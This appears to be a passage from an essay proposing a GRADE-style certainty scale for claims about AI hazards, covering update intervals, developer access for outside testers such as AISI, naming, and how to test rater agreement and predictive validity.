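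By May, Mythos Preview had succeeded in every attempt at AISI's six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and had finished The Last Ones in most of its attempts. The longest task in the collection takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could no longer measure the best models' time horizons well.

AISI's own forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range also proved wrong, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had already raised its forecasts throughout the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted.

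Living systematic reviews offer a way to keep ratings current. In a living review, researchers search for new studies at fixed intervals, often monthly, and update the review when important new evidence appears. Ratings of AI hazards could follow the same practice, with a limit of about six months. Raters would reassess a claim sooner if:

- a new model completes most of the longest tasks in the test
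- testers find a fault in the set-up
- someone runs a test closer to the target claim

The NCSC already gives similar advice. It tells organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

Careful rating may be too slow for the frequent updates that AI requires. The systems that Uuk and colleagues assessed were out of date by the time the assessment was published. Raters could save time by changing only the entries affected by new evidence. If AISI repaired the router and repeated the test, for instance, the judgement about the security team would stay the same. New evidence can also arrive quickly. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and published the results on 1 December. Even so, a panel that needs weeks to agree could not advise on an attack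 already under way. If nobody has time to update a rating, its publisher should mark it "expired" so that readers do not rely on it.

### Dependence on developers

Outside testers can rate only the models they can examine. AISI receives models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In a letter published in September 2026, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. A British minister later said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

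The form should therefore list the leading models that no outsider has tested. These models matter little to a claim that *some* model can do a task if another model has already done it. But if the claim is that *no* model can, raters should take off at least one level for selective reporting, because an untested model might be the exception. Lowering the rating alerts readers to the missing evidence, but outsiders need access to the model to supply it.

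### Why the scale should not use GRADE's name

The GRADE Working Group discourages "modified GRADE approaches", even when users believe they have good reasons for the changes. It says anyone who claims to have used GRADE should consider all eight domains, use the levels as the group defines them, and present the results in GRADE's evidence tables, preferably based on systematic reviews.

The proposed scale does not meet these conditions. It adds a domain for construct validity, drops the reasons for raising certainty, divides "very low" into three levels and gives two ratings instead of one. Calling it "GRADE for AI" would mislead readers who know what a GRADE rating means, so it needs its own name. Its users should credit GRADE for the borrowed parts but not claim to have applied GRADE.

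A different name does not fully answer the group's concern about competing scales. AI assessors already have other scales, including the one by Uuk and colleagues, and one more could make their findings harder to compare. To limit this problem, raters would use GRADE itself for measured effects on people, publish the nearest GRADE level beside each rating, and introduce the new scale only if it performed better in tests. The Working Group welcomes criticism and suggestions, so its members could later adopt any part that proved useful.

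### Would raters agree?

*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses* (Mustafa and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people who use GRADE reach similar ratings. The participants were 10 students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group. After two training exercises, each person rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE.

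The reliability of the students' ratings rose from 0.31 to 0.66 when they used GRADE, on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. For the Working Group's members, it rose from 0.27 to 0.72. GRADE therefore made ratings considerably more reliable than unaided judgement, at least among people with training and an interest in the method.

A test of the proposed scale could copy this design. Raters would assess perhaps 16 AI claims by impression, then with GRADE, then with the new scale. They should include employees of AI developers, critics of those companies and people with no stake in the debate. The claims would need to cover all six levels, so that raters could not agree by choosing the same level every time. Each group should rate some claims with GRADE last, in case practice alone improves agreement.

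### Would better-rated claims hold up?

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so a test also has to check ratings against later evidence. In *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*, Gartlehner and colleagues (2015) tried this with the version of GRADE that the United States' Evidence-based Practice Centers use.

Researchers started with Cochrane reviews that contained high-quality evidence and prepared 160 documents representing different levels of evidence on the same questions. Professional reviewers graded each document. The researchers then checked whether the document's estimate agreed with the one from the high-quality evidence.

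The grades were poor predictors of which estimates would hold up. When one estimate held up and another did not, reviewers had graded the first one higher between 56% and 58% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Estimates with high grades held up less often than expected. Those with the lowest grades held up more often than expected, which is another reason not to read a very low rating as "probably false".

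AI claims would be quicker to check, since many can be settled within a year or two. Researchers could collect claims that have a date and a threshold, have people rate them, and keep the ratings sealed until the dates pass. Using old claims would be faster, but raters might remember what happened. Each claim would need to predict the result that current evidence favours. AISI's forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy is one example, and it would count as a failure.

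If claims in the top three levels held up 85% of the time and claims in the bottom three held up 65% of the time, researchers would need about 73 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if many of the claims concerned the same few models, because one surprising release could make dozens of those claims fail together.

The likelihoods require a separate test of calibration. A forecaster could pass it while the certainty ratings failed, or the other way round.
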